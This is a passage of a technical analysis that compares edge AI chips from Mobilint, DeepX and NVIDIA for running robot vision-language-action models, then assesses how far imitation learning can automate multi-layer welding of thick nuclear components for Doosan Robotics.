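If a step processes one token, it uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition, or 6 billion operations in total. Twenty steps a second then need 0.12 TOPS, which is 0.15% of the throughput of a chip rated at 80 TOPS. Doubling the rating to 160 TOPS would not make the chip any faster at this task, but storing the parameters at 4 bits would double the limit to 40 steps a second.

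The example exaggerates the problem for most robot models, because they process the tokens of the images and the instruction together. The chip reads a parameter once and uses it for hundreds of tokens, so throughput matters more. Engineers estimate both times for each stage and take the longer one:

time = max (operations ÷ peak throughput, bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

π0 has about 2.4 billion parameters in its vision encoder and language model and 0.3 billion in its action expert. At 8 bits, the chip would read the large parts once (2.4 GB) and the action expert ten times (3 GB), making 5.4 GB for each block of movements. A bandwidth of 60 GB/s would allow 11 blocks a second and 270 GB/s would allow 50. The small action expert accounts for more than half of the reading, so reducing the number of passes can save more time than shrinking the large model.

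*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) compares Jetson Thor with NVIDIA's RTX 5090 desktop card and shows how misleading peak throughput can be. At 16 bits, Thor is rated slightly higher, at 250 trillion operations a second against 210 trillion, but the desktop card reads its memory more than six times as fast. The calculated minimum time for the docking model is 108 milliseconds on the desktop card and 340 on Thor. These minimums are optimistic, since the measured time on the desktop card was 225 milliseconds.

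### The chips of Mobilint, DeepX and NVIDIA

Mobilint has two relevant products, ARIES and REGULUS. ARIES is an accelerator that works alongside a computer. Singapore Technology Week's *On-Premises AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) gives the company's specification for the MLA100, a plug-in card with this chip. REGULUS is a smaller SoC with its own processor, image processor and video codec, according to EDACafe's *Mobilint Debut New AI Chips at Silicon Valley Summit*. It can run Linux without a separate computer, so it is closer in form to the planned robot chip than ARIES is.

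DeepX, the welding project's chip partner, makes the DX-M1 accelerator. *DX-M1 AI Accelerator Brief* (DeepX, 2026) gives the speed of the chip's memory connections but not their total bandwidth. DeepX's 2025 brochure lists four 16-bit channels, which together carry 8 bytes per transfer, or 48 GB/s at 6 billion transfers a second. The figures for Thor come from Xu and colleagues.

| | ARIES (MLA100 card) | REGULUS | DX-M1 | Jetson AGX Thor |
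|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Mobilint | Mobilint | DeepX | NVIDIA |
| Peak throughput (TOPS) | 80 | Over 10 | 25 | 258 / 517 / 1,035 |
| Number format | Probably 8-bit integer | Probably 8-bit integer | 8-bit integer | 16 / 8 / 4-bit floating point |
| Memory | 16 or 32 GB | Not given | Up to 8 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 66.7 GB/s | Not given | About 48 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Power | 25 W | Under 3 W | 1–5 W | 40–130 W |
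| Separate computer needed | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Mobilint advertises about 82% lower power consumption than "equivalent GPU solutions" but does not name them. The table gives little support for an advantage of that size over Thor. In 8-bit calculations, ARIES reaches 3.2 TOPS per watt, the DX-M1 reaches 5, and Thor reaches about 4 even at its maximum of 130 watts. Thor's figure also includes its main processor, while the two Korean accelerators need a separate computer. They use less power mainly because they perform fewer calculations per second, but they can still suit a robot that only needs a small model.

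*Mobilint NPU LLM Inference Demo Container*, from the Taiwanese industrial computer maker Advantech, lists measured speeds on ARIES for eight language models at 8 bits. Llama-3.2-3B, with about 3 billion parameters, ran at 12.2 tokens a second. The bandwidth limit from the worked example would be 22, so ARIES achieved a little over half of it, which is respectable for real software.

Processing the prompt was much slower. Llama took 1.22 seconds to read a 240-token prompt and produce its first output token. That work needs roughly 1.4 trillion operations, which a chip running at 80 TOPS would finish in 18 milliseconds. The measured time is more than 60 times as long.

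This is a bigger worry for robots than the bandwidth, because a vision-language-action model has to process a new prompt, full of image tokens, for every block of movements. At the rates Advantech measured for language models slightly smaller and slightly larger than π0's, processing π0's 800-token prompt alone would take about 1.5 to 3 seconds. The software may be handling the prompt in small pieces, in which case Mobilint could speed it up a great deal without changing the chip. Still, this stage would have to be at least ten times faster to be fast enough for a robot.

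DeepX says on its product page, *DX-M1*, that selected language models of about 4 billion parameters run at more than 10 tokens a second. The claim is plausible, because memory bandwidth would limit the speed to 12 tokens a second with 8-bit parameters, though DeepX may be storing them at fewer bits. Ten tokens a second is fast enough for a short written answer. A welding robot would more likely use a small vision model to find the joint, and the DX-M1 suits such models.

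### Robot models on edge hardware

Xu and colleagues tested the models on edge hardware, which means computers at or near the machine. They used two, a Jetson AGX Thor and an AMD processor with similar memory. Without optimisation, one call to a model on Thor took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. Only 10 of the 19 configurations produced movements as fast as the simulated robot carried them out, which was 20 per second.

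The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation in speed on Thor. VLA-0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 both have between 3 and 4 billion parameters, but VLA-0 was 53 times slower. VLA-0 outputs its movements as text, digit by digit, and needs 208 tokens for one call. A buyer can therefore infer very little about speed from a statement that a chip "runs a 3-billion-parameter robot model".

Optimisation helped greatly, with the largest gains coming from software that combines many small calculations into a few large ones and from quantisation, which stores the parameters using fewer bits. *EdgeVLN* (2026) adds measurements of power and success rates for a navigation model that guides a robot through buildings. The success rates come from 1,839 simulated journeys and the other figures from a real Jetson Orin NX, a smaller computer than Thor.

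| Model and task | Device | Time before and after | Power | Effect of compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, arm movements | Jetson AGX Thor | 318 → 44 ms per block | 40–130 W (rated) | Similarity to 16-bit movements at least 0.93 |
| GR00T N1.7, arm movements | Jetson AGX Thor | 119 → 46 ms per block | 40–130 W (rated) | Similarity to 16-bit movements at least 0.93 |
| StreamVLN, navigation | Jetson Orin NX | 13.98 → 0.67 s per step | 10.9 → 17.0 W (measured) | Success 57.7 → 57.3% |

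The similarity score compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and identical directions score 1. At 8 bits it stayed at 0.998 or higher. The lower limit of 0.93 is for 4 bits and corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees, which could matter in precise work. Xu and colleagues also found that compiling π0.5, which is meant to change only its speed, could flip a command to the gripper. A robot maker should therefore repeat its task tests after every such optimisation.

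StreamVLN lost almost no quality and became faster, but the speedup depended on the uncompressed model being too large for the computer's memory. The computer had to fetch part of that model from storage for every token. One 4-bit version fitted into memory but still took 21 seconds per step, longer than the uncompressed model. *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (2026) offers an explanation for such cases. A chip that cannot calculate efficiently with 4-bit numbers has to convert them back first, which can take longer than the time saved by using a smaller model.

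Tests on real robots also show that using fewer bits does not always make a robot perform worse. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the robot model OpenVLA succeeded in 71.3% of trials at 16 bits, 71.9% at 4 bits and 58.1% at 8 bits, with 80 trials per number format. Rounding can hardly explain the drop at 8 bits, since 4-bit numbers are coarser. Slow 8-bit software is a more likely cause, because even the right movement can fail if it comes too late. With 80 trials per format, the gap could also be chance. The result doesn't count against 8-bit chips themselves, but it means Mobilint needs success rates from a real arm, not just a claim that its 8-bit models are nearly as accurate.

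Once Xu and colleagues had optimised GR00T N1.7, preparing the images on the CPU took 39% of the remaining time. Thor has 14 fast CPU cores. REGULUS has Arm Cortex-A53 cores, according to *Mobilint Edge AI roadmap ARIES REGULUS multi-LLM PCIe card* (2026). These are much slower and designed to save energy. If the cobot chip kept such cores and used them to prepare images, they could limit the model's speed even with an excellent NPU.

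### What is known of the cobot chip

ZDNet Korea reported on 28 September 2026 that Mobilint leads the AI chip work in Doosan Robotics' project. Mobilint will develop the chip, an NPU, along with a software development kit, and test how they work with the robot platform. Doosan had not named the NPU's designer in its own announcement. Neither company has published the chip's throughput, memory, bandwidth, power consumption or manufacturing process.

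The nearest specification is for a chip that Mobilint is developing with Semifive, a Korean company that turns chip designs into finished products. According to Semifive's announcement, published by Design & Reuse as *SEMIFIVE Signs Turnkey Contract with Mobilint to Develop Robotics AI Chip* (2026), Mobilint sets the performance targets, and Semifive does the detailed design, packaging, testing and mass production. The chip will have LPDDR6 memory, a fast PCIe Gen6 connection and UCIe-S, a standard for joining several small chips in one package. The announcement gives agricultural robots as an example use, so the chip is most probably part of Daedong's project.

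The robot AI chip that Semifive and Mobilint are developing could also be the basis for Doosan's chip. In the Korean version of the announcement, which iNews24 covered in *세미파이브, 모빌린트와 로봇용 AI 반도체 개발 계약 체결* (2026), Semifive describes the product more broadly as a chip for industrial robots. With UCIe-S, Mobilint could in principle reuse the same NPU in several products and combine it with a different control chip for each customer. No announcement confirms such a plan.

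LPDDR6 is two generations newer than the LPDDR4X memory on the ARIES card, so it should help with the main hardware weakness. But bandwidth also depends on the number of memory channels, which Semifive has not published. The earlier calculation for π0 suggests that Doosan Robotics might need at least 54 GB/s at 8 bits to produce ten blocks a second, which Jiang and colleagues treat as an acceptable rate. If the chip achieved a little over half of its theoretical limit, as ARIES did with Llama, it would need about 100 GB/s. That is one and a half times the bandwidth of ARIES and well below Thor's, so it looks like a realistic target for a low-power chip.

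The industrial humanoid may need only a small model if it does a narrow set of factory tasks, but it will probably need a larger one if it has to follow new instructions. Jiang and colleagues also calculated times for a larger version of π0 with 9.1 billion parameters. It would read about 22.6 GB per block at 8 bits, four times as much as the original, and even Thor would produce only 3.9 blocks a second at 16 bits.

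Mobilint also has to settle the design years before the robots go on sale. All 18 models that Xu and colleagues tested came out in 2025 or 2026, and they already differ greatly in how they generate movements. A chip with circuits tailored to today's action experts might run the models of 2031 badly. Extra bandwidth and a flexible processor would be safer than higher TOPS.

### A Korean chip or NVIDIA's software

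When Mobilint and the industrial software company POSCO DX announced a partnership in April 2026, they gave the usual reasons for using a local NPU: security, fast response, lower power consumption and lower cost. ZDNet Korea's *모빌린트, 포스코DX와 산업 AI 시장 공략 변격화* also reports that POSCO DX had invested about 3 billion won in Mobilint, so neither company is a neutral source.

Jiang and colleagues calculated that a nearby server with a consumer graphics card would respond sooner than Thor inside the robot, even over Wi-Fi, which weakens the speed argument for built-in chips. They work for NVIDIA, which sells both products, and their calculation assumes a steady connection, which metal and machinery in a factory may disrupt. But a cobot usually stays in one place, where it can easily be connected by cable. The case for a built-in computer is stronger for a humanoid that moves around the factory.

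Thor also works without a network, so keeping data inside the machine does not require a Korean chip either. Low power consumption is more useful, because a 20-watt chip would be much easier to cool inside a sealed robot arm than a 100-watt computer and would drain less of a mobile robot's battery. The better fit with Doosan's arms is another advantage. A domestic chip would make Doosan Robotics less dependent on NVIDIA but more dependent on one start-up and its partners.

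NVIDIA's strongest advantage is its software. Xu and colleagues also ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on the AMD computer, whose memory is almost as fast as Thor's. Before optimisation, the AMD computer was 2 to 2.5 times slower than Thor. With the best software available for each, it was 5.7 to 7.8 times slower, because the most effective tools exist only for NVIDIA's hardware. Even on that hardware, these tools cover only two of the 18 models. Mobilint, a smaller company, would start from a position more like AMD's and would have to write the missing software.

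Robot models can run without an NVIDIA processor. The Korean company Nota ran SmolVLA, a robot model with 0.45 billion parameters, on a Qualcomm chip and cut the time it takes to generate movements from 218 to 31 milliseconds, Digital Today reported. Mouro (2026) published a guide to running the much larger π0.5 on the same chip's NPUs.

In LG's humanoid project, Nota is responsible for adapting the robot model to Mobilint's NPU, according to Edaily. Doosan's list of partners names no one for this job. Doosan Robotics might benefit from Nota's work for LG, since both projects use Mobilint's technology, but a competitor's consortium may not share that work.

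Mobilint says its software supports more than 490 AI models, and the examples it gives are vision and language models. In April 2026 it agreed with Lotte Innovate, the IT company of the Lotte group, to test its NPUs in humanoids and other physical AI. ZDNet Korea's *모빌린트, 롯데이노베이트와 NPU 스마트 인프라 최적화 협력* reports that Lotte Innovate is developing vision-language-action models. The partnership could therefore produce the most important measurement, which is how a complete robot model runs on Mobilint's hardware. Speakers at a parliamentary forum in July asked for large trials and commercial references to provide this kind of evidence, according to 안 (2026), in *피지컬 AI 뜨자 판 커진 AI칩…"K-AP 사업 육성해야" [현장]*.

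Chiang (2026) reports in *Mobilint touts NPU for physical AI* that Mobilint's chief executive, Shin Dong-joo, considers the next two to three years crucial for Korean NPUs in physical AI. The timing favours NVIDIA, because the cobot chip may not be ready until 2030, after that period has ended. Mobilint will have to win its first robot customers with the chips it already sells.

Jetson Thor is the only NVIDIA component of Doosan's Agentic Robot OS that has to be inside the finished robot. The others that NVIDIA lists, Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab, the Cosmos world models and the Newton physics engine, are development tools. Doosan could train a model with these tools and then convert it for Mobilint's chip, so the two plans are compatible. But it would have to check that the converted model still works and, if it sold both versions of the robot, keep the software for each up to date.

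In April 2026, Doosan Robotics and NVIDIA discussed common interfaces between AI and robots, standard control protocols and safety limits, The Korea Herald reported. If Doosan keeps these interfaces independent of the processor, it can replace Thor later without rewriting all the software that runs on it. Using functions that only NVIDIA provides would make the change harder with each new product. The partners want to launch an industrial humanoid in 2028, so Doosan's engineers may already have years of experience with Thor by the time the Korean chip is ready.

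## Experiments in teaching robots to weld

The welding project can run on existing chips, so its success depends mainly on how much of a welder's skill a robot can learn. Researchers have made most of the necessary steps work on small test plates, but doing the same on thick nuclear components is much harder.

In arc welding, an electric arc melts the edges of two metal parts, and a filler wire usually adds more metal. The molten metal under the torch, called the weld pool, hardens into a ridge called a bead. Each trip along the joint is a pass, and one or more passes at the same depth form a layer. In gas metal arc welding, often called MIG, the arc burns from the filler wire. In TIG welding, it burns from a tungsten electrode that does not melt, which is slower but gives the welder finer control. Doosan Robotics' announcement does not specify the process.

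### The steps from camera to weld

A robot that learns from a welder and then welds a deep joint on its own needs roughly this sequence:

1. A camera locates the joint.
2. Software aligns the digital twin with the real workpiece.
3. Sensors record how a skilled welder moves the torch.
4. Imitation learning turns the recordings into a policy, a neural network that chooses the torch's next movement.
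5. A planner divides the joint into layers and passes.
6. Sensors follow the joint during welding, and the robot corrects its path.

The announcement covers the first five steps but does not mention correction during welding. *Vision-Based Autonomous Robotic Arc Welding*, a review of the field, also lists the choice of welding settings and quality control.

*A Dual-Modal Robot Welding Trajectory Generation Scheme for Motion* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how a robot can find a joint. One network locates the steel plate in the camera image, and another marks the pixels that belong to the joint. The software keeps only the 3D camera points that match those pixels, divides the joint into cross-sections 2 millimetres apart and finds the corners of the groove in each. The researchers trained the first network on 1,060 photographs, which they turned into 10,600 by rotating, blurring and otherwise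 altering them.

The digital twin starts as a design drawing, but the real part never matches it exactly, so software has to shift and adjust the model until it fits the measured points. Fiorini, Muradore and Visentin propose such a correction for welding robots in *Clothoid-based CAD Model Compensation for Precise Welding in Manufacturing Processes*. The usual alternative with a cobot is to guide the arm around the workpiece by hand. They describe this as tiring, often inaccurate, and slow because the operator has to repeat it for every part.

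*Construction and Validation of a Digital Twin-Driven Virtual-Reality Fusion Control Platform* describes a test on a three-bladed propeller in which engineers used a digital twin to program the torch path and monitor the robot in real time. The twin would also need a physical model of the heat to predict whether the metal will fuse or bend.

Planning the layers is largely geometry. Li and colleagues give every bead the same cross-section, 13 square millimetres, and stack these areas until they fill the groove. Where the groove is larger than planned, the robot slows down to deposit more metal:

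new speed = standard speed × standard area ÷ actual area

A bead that has to fill 13 square millimetres needs the standard speed of 6 millimetres a second, and one that has to fill 15.6 square millimetres needs a slower speed of 5 millimetres a second.

Even a good plan goes wrong once welding starts because, according to *StripePoint-YOLO*, parts do not fit together exactly, heat distorts them, and the groove varies along its length. Glare from the arc, flying droplets of metal, fumes and reflections also make these changes harder for cameras to detect.

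Computing speed is less of a problem here. *Real-Time Lightweight Weld Seam Keypoint Detection and Tracking via an Improved SimCC* reports a network that finds the joint in 17 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. At the tested welding speed of 2.5 millimetres a second, the torch moves only 0.04 millimetres in that time, so even a processor ten times slower would be fast enough.

### Recording a welder's skill

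The torch's movement is fairly easy to record. *WeldAR* (2026) describes a training system for beginners with a virtual-reality headset inside the welding helmet and a tracking device on the torch. During real MIG welding it measures four quantities:

- the distance from the torch tip to the metal
- the torch's angle to the surface
- its angle to the direction of travel
- its speed along the joint

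Engineers can use the same position data to calculate the weaving, including its width, its rhythm and the pause at each side. They also need the current, voltage and wire feed, because the same movement produces different welds at different settings.

A network trained only on torch data can learn the wrong behavior. For example, if a welder slows down because the weld pool has become too narrow, the network may learn to slow down at that place on every workpiece, because it has no images of the pool.

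*Improving Welding Robotization via Operator Skill Identification, Modeling, and Human-Machine Collaboration* (2024) proposes a way to capture why welders move as they do. Several welders would make the same reference piece while one camera filmed the weld pool, another filmed the welder's body, and sensors measured the movements. Researchers would then interview each welder about the decisions behind the movements. This is only a plan for an experiment, but it shows how much Doosan Robotics would have to record to justify its talk of tacit knowledge.

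Another approach is to have the welder control the robot remotely. Cao (2026), in *Robotizing Complex Welding Processes Through Imitation Learning and Generative Models*, combined remote control with virtual reality to collect demonstrations. The robot can make every movement recorded this way, and the welder works from sensor images that the robot can also use later. But welders have to learn an unfamiliar way of working, so their first recordings may not show their full skill.

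Welders can also turn their wrists faster than a robot can follow. In *Teleoperated welding by learning welder's torch maneuvering*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) built a mechanism that turns the torch at up to 272 degrees a second, 27% faster than welders do. They describe rotational speed as a major limitation of conventional industrial robots. Cobots are usually even slower, so Doosan Robotics will have to check that its arms can follow the recorded movements.

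### How imitation learning works

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it as ordinary regression, in which engineers collect demonstrations, choose a network and adjust it until its predictions resemble the expert's actions. In formula form, training minimises

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖π_θ(s_i) − a_i‖

Here s_i is what the sensors measured at moment i, such as the shape of the groove and the position of the torch. The welder's action at that moment is a_i, and π_θ(s_i) is the action the network predicts. N is the number of recorded moments, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. If the welder moved the torch 0.50 millimetres forward and 0.20 to the left, and the network predicted 0.45 and 0.30, the errors of 0.05 and 0.10 add up to 0.15 millimetres.

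*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a soldering robot trained with this sum of absolute errors. The researchers rejected reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error, because the trials repeatedly broke the soldering tip and the cable. Welding has the same problem, since a failed trial can ruin the workpiece.

A network that predicts the average of the recorded movements can fail at weaving. If half of the recorded welders swing the torch left first and the other half swing it right, the network will move the torch straight ahead. One remedy is to train the network to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, which is the training objective that *A Review of Embodied Grasping* gives. A suitable network can then assign high probability to both directions and choose one.

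A more serious problem is that small errors accumulate. If a policy gives ten commands a second and each moves the torch 0.01 millimetres too far left, the torch will be 10 millimetres off course after 100 seconds. The policy can detect the drift with a camera, but skilled welders rarely drift so far, so the recordings contain few examples of how to correct it. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

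*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to let the policy run and collect corrections in the situations it gets into. Action chunking also helps, because the policy makes fewer separate decisions.

In multi-layer welding, a mistake in one layer affects the next. If the first layer is too low on one side, the second starts from an uneven surface. Recordings of skilled welders will mostly show good first layers, so Doosan Robotics should also record welders welding over bad ones.

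According to the survey *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation*, the quality of the demonstrations limits how well a policy can perform. This is slightly too strict for welding, because a network trained on many recordings can average out individual welders' random slips. But it can't learn a better technique than the welders used, and it will copy any mistake they all make.

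### What the welding experiments found

*Teaching robots to weld by leveraging human expertise* (Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the experiment closest to Doosan Robotics' plan. A skilled welder welded straight and arc-shaped grooves in stainless steel while a tracking system recorded the work. The researchers stored the torch speed, arc length, angle, current and wire feed in a skill library. For a new joint, their software divided the curve into pieces that resembled those in the library and used the corresponding settings. The robot then welded more complicated curves that the welder had not demonstrated, and the quality was on par with the welder's.

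This is good evidence that a robot can reuse a person's settings on a new shape. But looking up settings for each piece of a curve is simpler than reacting to an unexpected gap. The comparison with a single skilled welder is also weak evidence of how the method would handle different people's techniques.

Cao's work comes closer to learning those reactions. It applies adversarial imitation to TIG welding: a second network is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the welder's, and the policy is trained to make them harder to tell apart. Cao combines this with a learned model of how the weld develops, so the policy can learn partly from predicted welds instead of real ones that waste metal. The method suits tacit skill better than a library of settings does, but it depends on good predictions of the weld pool.

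Ma and colleagues worked on repairing spent nuclear fuel pools, where large deformations make it hard to fit the parts together evenly. Their system made a high-quality root pass, the first pass at the bottom of a joint, across a gap of 5 millimetres. A gap that wide is hard to weld because the molten metal has little to rest on. An operator controlled the torch remotely, so the result is better evidence for using robots in difficult nuclear welds than for replacing the welder's judgement.

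Li and colleagues achieved precise multi-layer welding without demonstrations. They placed flat plates with V-shaped joints at random positions and had an industrial robot find and weld them. They report a system accuracy of 0.208 millimetres, and the weld's width varied by no more than 0.15 millimetres in either direction. For a weld with three layers and six passes, the software generated about 600 torch positions.

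*Towards a Uniform Welding Quality* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that filled a joint in a steel plate 20 millimetres thick with five layers in nine passes. The robot wove the torch from side to side and slowed it near the edges. Ultrasonic testing found no defects. The method used a mathematical model of the heat and no machine learning.

Four years before the project began, a conventional program had already welded as many layers as Doosan Robotics is targeting, although on a flat test plate. Imitation learning needs to offer some other advantage, such as handling irregular gaps or reducing the time engineers spend on programming. A fair test would compare welds made on the same irregular joints by an imitation-trained robot and by a robot using a conventional planner.

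Robots can also learn without copying a person. *Learning and Adaptation in Wire Arc Additive Manufacturing Bead Geometry Control* (2026) covers a process that builds metal parts from weld beads. A network learned how torch speed and wire feed affect each bead's height and width, and a controller used its predictions to adjust both settings during welding. The beads were much more even than with constant settings. A welding robot could use the same method to keep an early layer from spoiling the next. It would need measurements of beads instead of recordings of experts.

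### What 95% agreement could mean

There are many ways to calculate how well two paths agree. Imagine that a robot copies a welder's path perfectly except that it stays 2 millimetres too far to one side for the whole length. The welder weaves across a width of 10 millimetres. Depending on the formula, the agreement is anywhere between 0 and 100%:

| Way of calculating agreement | Result |
|---|---|
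| Share of points within 3 mm of the welder's path | 100% |
| Share of points within 1 mm of the welder's path | 0% |
| 100% minus the average deviation as a share of the weaving width | 80% |
| Correlation between the two sideways movements | 100% |

Doosan Robotics could pass its own test under two of these formulas even if the torch missed the centre of the joint. The target is meaningful only if the company sets the formula and the tolerance before the trial.

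Even a strict formula could give misleading results. If the robot weaves with the same rhythm as the welder but starts on the opposite side, the two torches are at times 10 millimetres apart, yet the welds may be equally good. If the score is the share of points that match, 95% leaves 50 millimetres of a one-metre weld unmatched. If those 50 millimetres are in one stretch and miss the side of the joint, the weld would probably fail inspection.

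The experiments also need a standard for the correct path, because two skilled welders will not move identically, and neither will one welder on two attempts. Doosan Robotics should measure this variation first, since a robot that matches one welder's path to 95% would be no worse than a colleague who matches it to 90%. A welder also adjusts the path to the gap in each joint. The robot can't weld the same joint again, so it will need a near-identical copy, and repeating the welder's path exactly would be wrong wherever the two joints differ.

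### Is 3 millimetres accurate enough?

Lu and colleagues used welding wire 1.2 millimetres thick, a typical size, so an error of 3 millimetres is two and a half times the wire's thickness. The groove in their test plate was 6 millimetres wide at the bottom, so a torch aimed at the middle would hit the side wall if it were 3 millimetres off. Near the top, the groove was more than 20 millimetres wide, so the same error would matter much less.

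Most errors in published experiments are smaller than Doosan Robotics' limit. *A novel welding path generation method for robotic multi-layer multi-pass welding* (2023) reports a root mean square error below 0.771 millimetres. In *Vision-assisted programming of collaborative robotic welding paths from operator-defined trajectories* (2026), an operator marks the desired path on the workpiece and cameras reconstruct it for a cobot, with an average error of 0.98 millimetres.

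*Enhanced Seam Segmentation for Automated Welding Robot in Construction Through Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that better training of the detection network reduced the average error in locating the joint's centre from 24.12 to 2.47 millimetres, which is close to the target.

| Source | What the error describes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Corner points of the groove | 0.238 mm on average |
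| *A novel welding path generation method for robotic multi-layer multi-pass welding* | Multi-layer welding path | Below 0.771 mm (root mean square) |
| *Vision-assisted programming of collaborative robotic welding paths from operator-defined trajectories* | Path marked by an operator | 0.98 mm on average |
| *Enhanced Seam Segmentation for Automated Welding Robot in Construction Through Transfer Learning* | Centre of the joint, before laser correction | 2.47 ± 0.78 mm on average |
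| Doosan Robotics' target | Welding path | Within ±3 mm |

These figures measure different things. Most are averages, while ±3 millimetres is a limit, and an average error can be below 3 millimetres even when many individual errors are above it. If the 0.78 in the construction experiment is a standard deviation and the errors are normally distributed, about a quarter of them exceeded 3 millimetres.

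However, the construction robot corrected its path for this error before it started welding, using a laser to measure the remaining offset. Doosan Robotics may plan something similar, with a rough path from the camera and a finer correction afterwards. In that case, an error of 3 millimetres would be reasonable for the rough path. If the torch were still off by that much during welding, the error would be too large for the bottom of a narrow groove.

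Test results also depend on how path error is measured. *Bayesian Variational Neural Architecture Search for Lightweight Weld Seam Feature Point Detection* describes real MIG welding tests in which researchers switched off the power, guided the robot along the joint by hand and touched each reference point with the torch tip. They then compared the path during welding with this reference. The method is simple and repeatable, but heat can move the joint after the reference is measured. A test institute could therefore record a small path error even though the torch was missing the joint.

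### Why a matching path can still give a bad weld

Arc welding is meant to fuse the parts through enough of their thickness, and *Robust Monitoring of Arc Welding Processes* (2026) calls adequate penetration the central task. Penetration depends heavily on heat, which a comparison of paths leaves out.

Lu and colleagues welded at 270 amperes and 30 volts, or 8,100 watts. At 15 millimetres a second, the arc supplies 8,100 ÷ 15 = 540 joules per millimetre of torch travel, ignoring losses. At half that speed, it supplies 1,080 joules per millimetre. Torches moving at these two speeds can follow the same line and both score 100% for path agreement, although the slower one puts twice as much heat into the weld. Too little heat can leave the parts unfused, while too much can burn through thin metal or weaken the surrounding steel.

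In the model that Lu and colleagues used, tilting the torch by 29.7 degrees near the groove wall reduces the heat by about 13%, so their robot compensated by slowing from 15 to about 13 millimetres a second. A robot that copied only the path of a welder's torch would miss both the tilt and the change in speed.

Some defects have nothing to do with the torch's movement. A draught can blow away the shielding gas that keeps air off the molten metal, and moisture or dirt can leave gas bubbles in the weld. A policy would need other sensors to detect these problems, or people would have to prevent them.

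박 notes that even small errors or defects are unacceptable in welds on nuclear reactors and steam generators. Loukas et al. (2022), in *A sensor enabled robotic strategy*, explain that if inspectors find bubbles or missing fusion only after the joint has been filled, the manufacturer must rework or even scrap the part. Doosan Robotics could make its targets much more informative by adding the share of welds that pass ultrasonic or X-ray inspection without repair.

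### Halving the working time

*Minimalist Regression Network with Reinforced Gradients and Weighted Estimates* (2016) reports that manually welding a single thick joint in multiple passes takes even highly skilled welders about one work shift on average. But much of a welding job consists of other tasks, such as positioning the parts, tack welding, preheating, grinding between layers and inspection.

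Take an illustrative job of 100 hours in which the arc burns for 30:

| | Welding | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 hours | 70 hours | 100 hours |
| Welding twice as fast | 15 hours | 70 hours | 85 hours |
| Everything twice as fast | 15 hours | 35 hours | 50 hours |

Doubling the welding speed saves only 15 hours, and even if welding took no time, the job would still last 70 hours. To halve the total, Doosan Robotics has to make large cuts in preparation and handling, so its plan to start with tack welding and preheating is sensible. A robot also needs no rest breaks, which could save more time on long joints.

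At the same power, doubling the welding speed halves the heat per millimetre, so the robot needs a higher current or another way to keep the weld sound. A single 15-hour repair would cancel all the time saved by welding faster.

The result also depends on what it is compared with. Sarivan, of Aalborg University, says manufacturers of one-off products have to reprogram their welding robots for every new order. In the American Welding Society's *Physical AI*, David Pietrocola, who runs the welding software company Cohesive Robotics, calls programming a major bottleneck, especially for smaller businesses. He sells a product meant to remove that bottleneck, but the problem is real for anyone who welds many different parts.

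If Doosan Robotics compares its system with a robot that engineers program by hand, automatic path generation alone might achieve most of the 50% saving. A human welder needs no robot program, so compared with manual work the software would save no time unless the robot also welded or prepared the joint faster. The fairest measure for a factory would be total working time per accepted weld, including set-up and repairs.

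### From test plates to thick components

Lu and colleagues needed five layers for 20 millimetres of steel. Reactor vessel walls are typically around 200 millimetres thick. A groove 100 millimetres deep and 20 wide on average would have a cross-section of 2,000 square millimetres, so filling it with the 13-square-millimetre beads that Li and colleagues used would take about 150 passes. Larger beads would reduce the number, but the minimum of "five or more layers" would still fill only a small part of such a joint.

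The number of passes matters because each one can introduce a defect. If every pass has an independent 99% chance of being sound, all nine passes of a test weld will be sound 91% of the time. For 150 passes, the figure falls to 22%. In practice the chances are not independent, and a later pass can remelt and repair an earlier defect, but success on a thin plate is still weak evidence of reliability on a thick one.

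Thick parts draw heat away from the weld faster than thin ones, which is one reason for preheating, and repeated heating and cooling builds up stress in the metal. In a deep groove, the torch has less room and the bottom may be hidden from the camera. Most experiments use flat plates, which avoids these difficulties as well as the curved surfaces and awkward welding positions of real components.

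A short experiment also can't show how the metal will age. Ultrasonic testing may find no cracks on the day of the weld, but a nuclear component has to stay tough for decades under heat, pressure and sometimes radiation. Engineers cut up and break test pieces to measure strength and toughness, but some damage develops only in service.

Thick welds take a long time to make and provide little variety in training data. A joint that takes several days to fill produces many sensor readings, but they all come from one workpiece and perhaps one welder. Variety in gaps, materials and mistakes is more useful for training the policy than additional readings from the same weld. In 45 months, Doosan Robotics can probably record many small test pieces but only a limited number of thick ones, so it will have to show that skills learned on the small pieces still work at full thickness.

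## Factory experience and welding labour

Nuclear manufacturers mechanised their longest welds decades before robots could learn from people. A reactor pressure vessel consists mainly of thick forged steel rings. To join two rings, workers lay them on motor-driven rollers that turn them slowly beneath a welding head. They usually use submerged arc welding, in which the arc burns under a layer of powder that keeps air away from the molten metal. An operator sets the current and speed, watches the machine and clears away the hardened powder between passes. Other machines melt a wide strip of stainless steel, instead of a wire, onto the inside of the vessel to protect it from corrosion.

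Steam generators also contain many machine-made welds. Thousands of thin tubes carry hot water from the reactor, and their heat boils the water in a second circuit around them. Small automatic TIG heads circle the end of each tube and weld it to a thick perforated plate.

People still do much of the welding for brackets, supports, small pipes and repairs. These welds are short, their shapes vary, and a large machine may not fit around them. Doosan Robotics has not listed the welds it wants to automate, but a light arm that workers can move suits these jobs much better than the main joints of a vessel. Five weld layers are a reasonable target for a bracket or a pipe.

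### Tack welding and preheating

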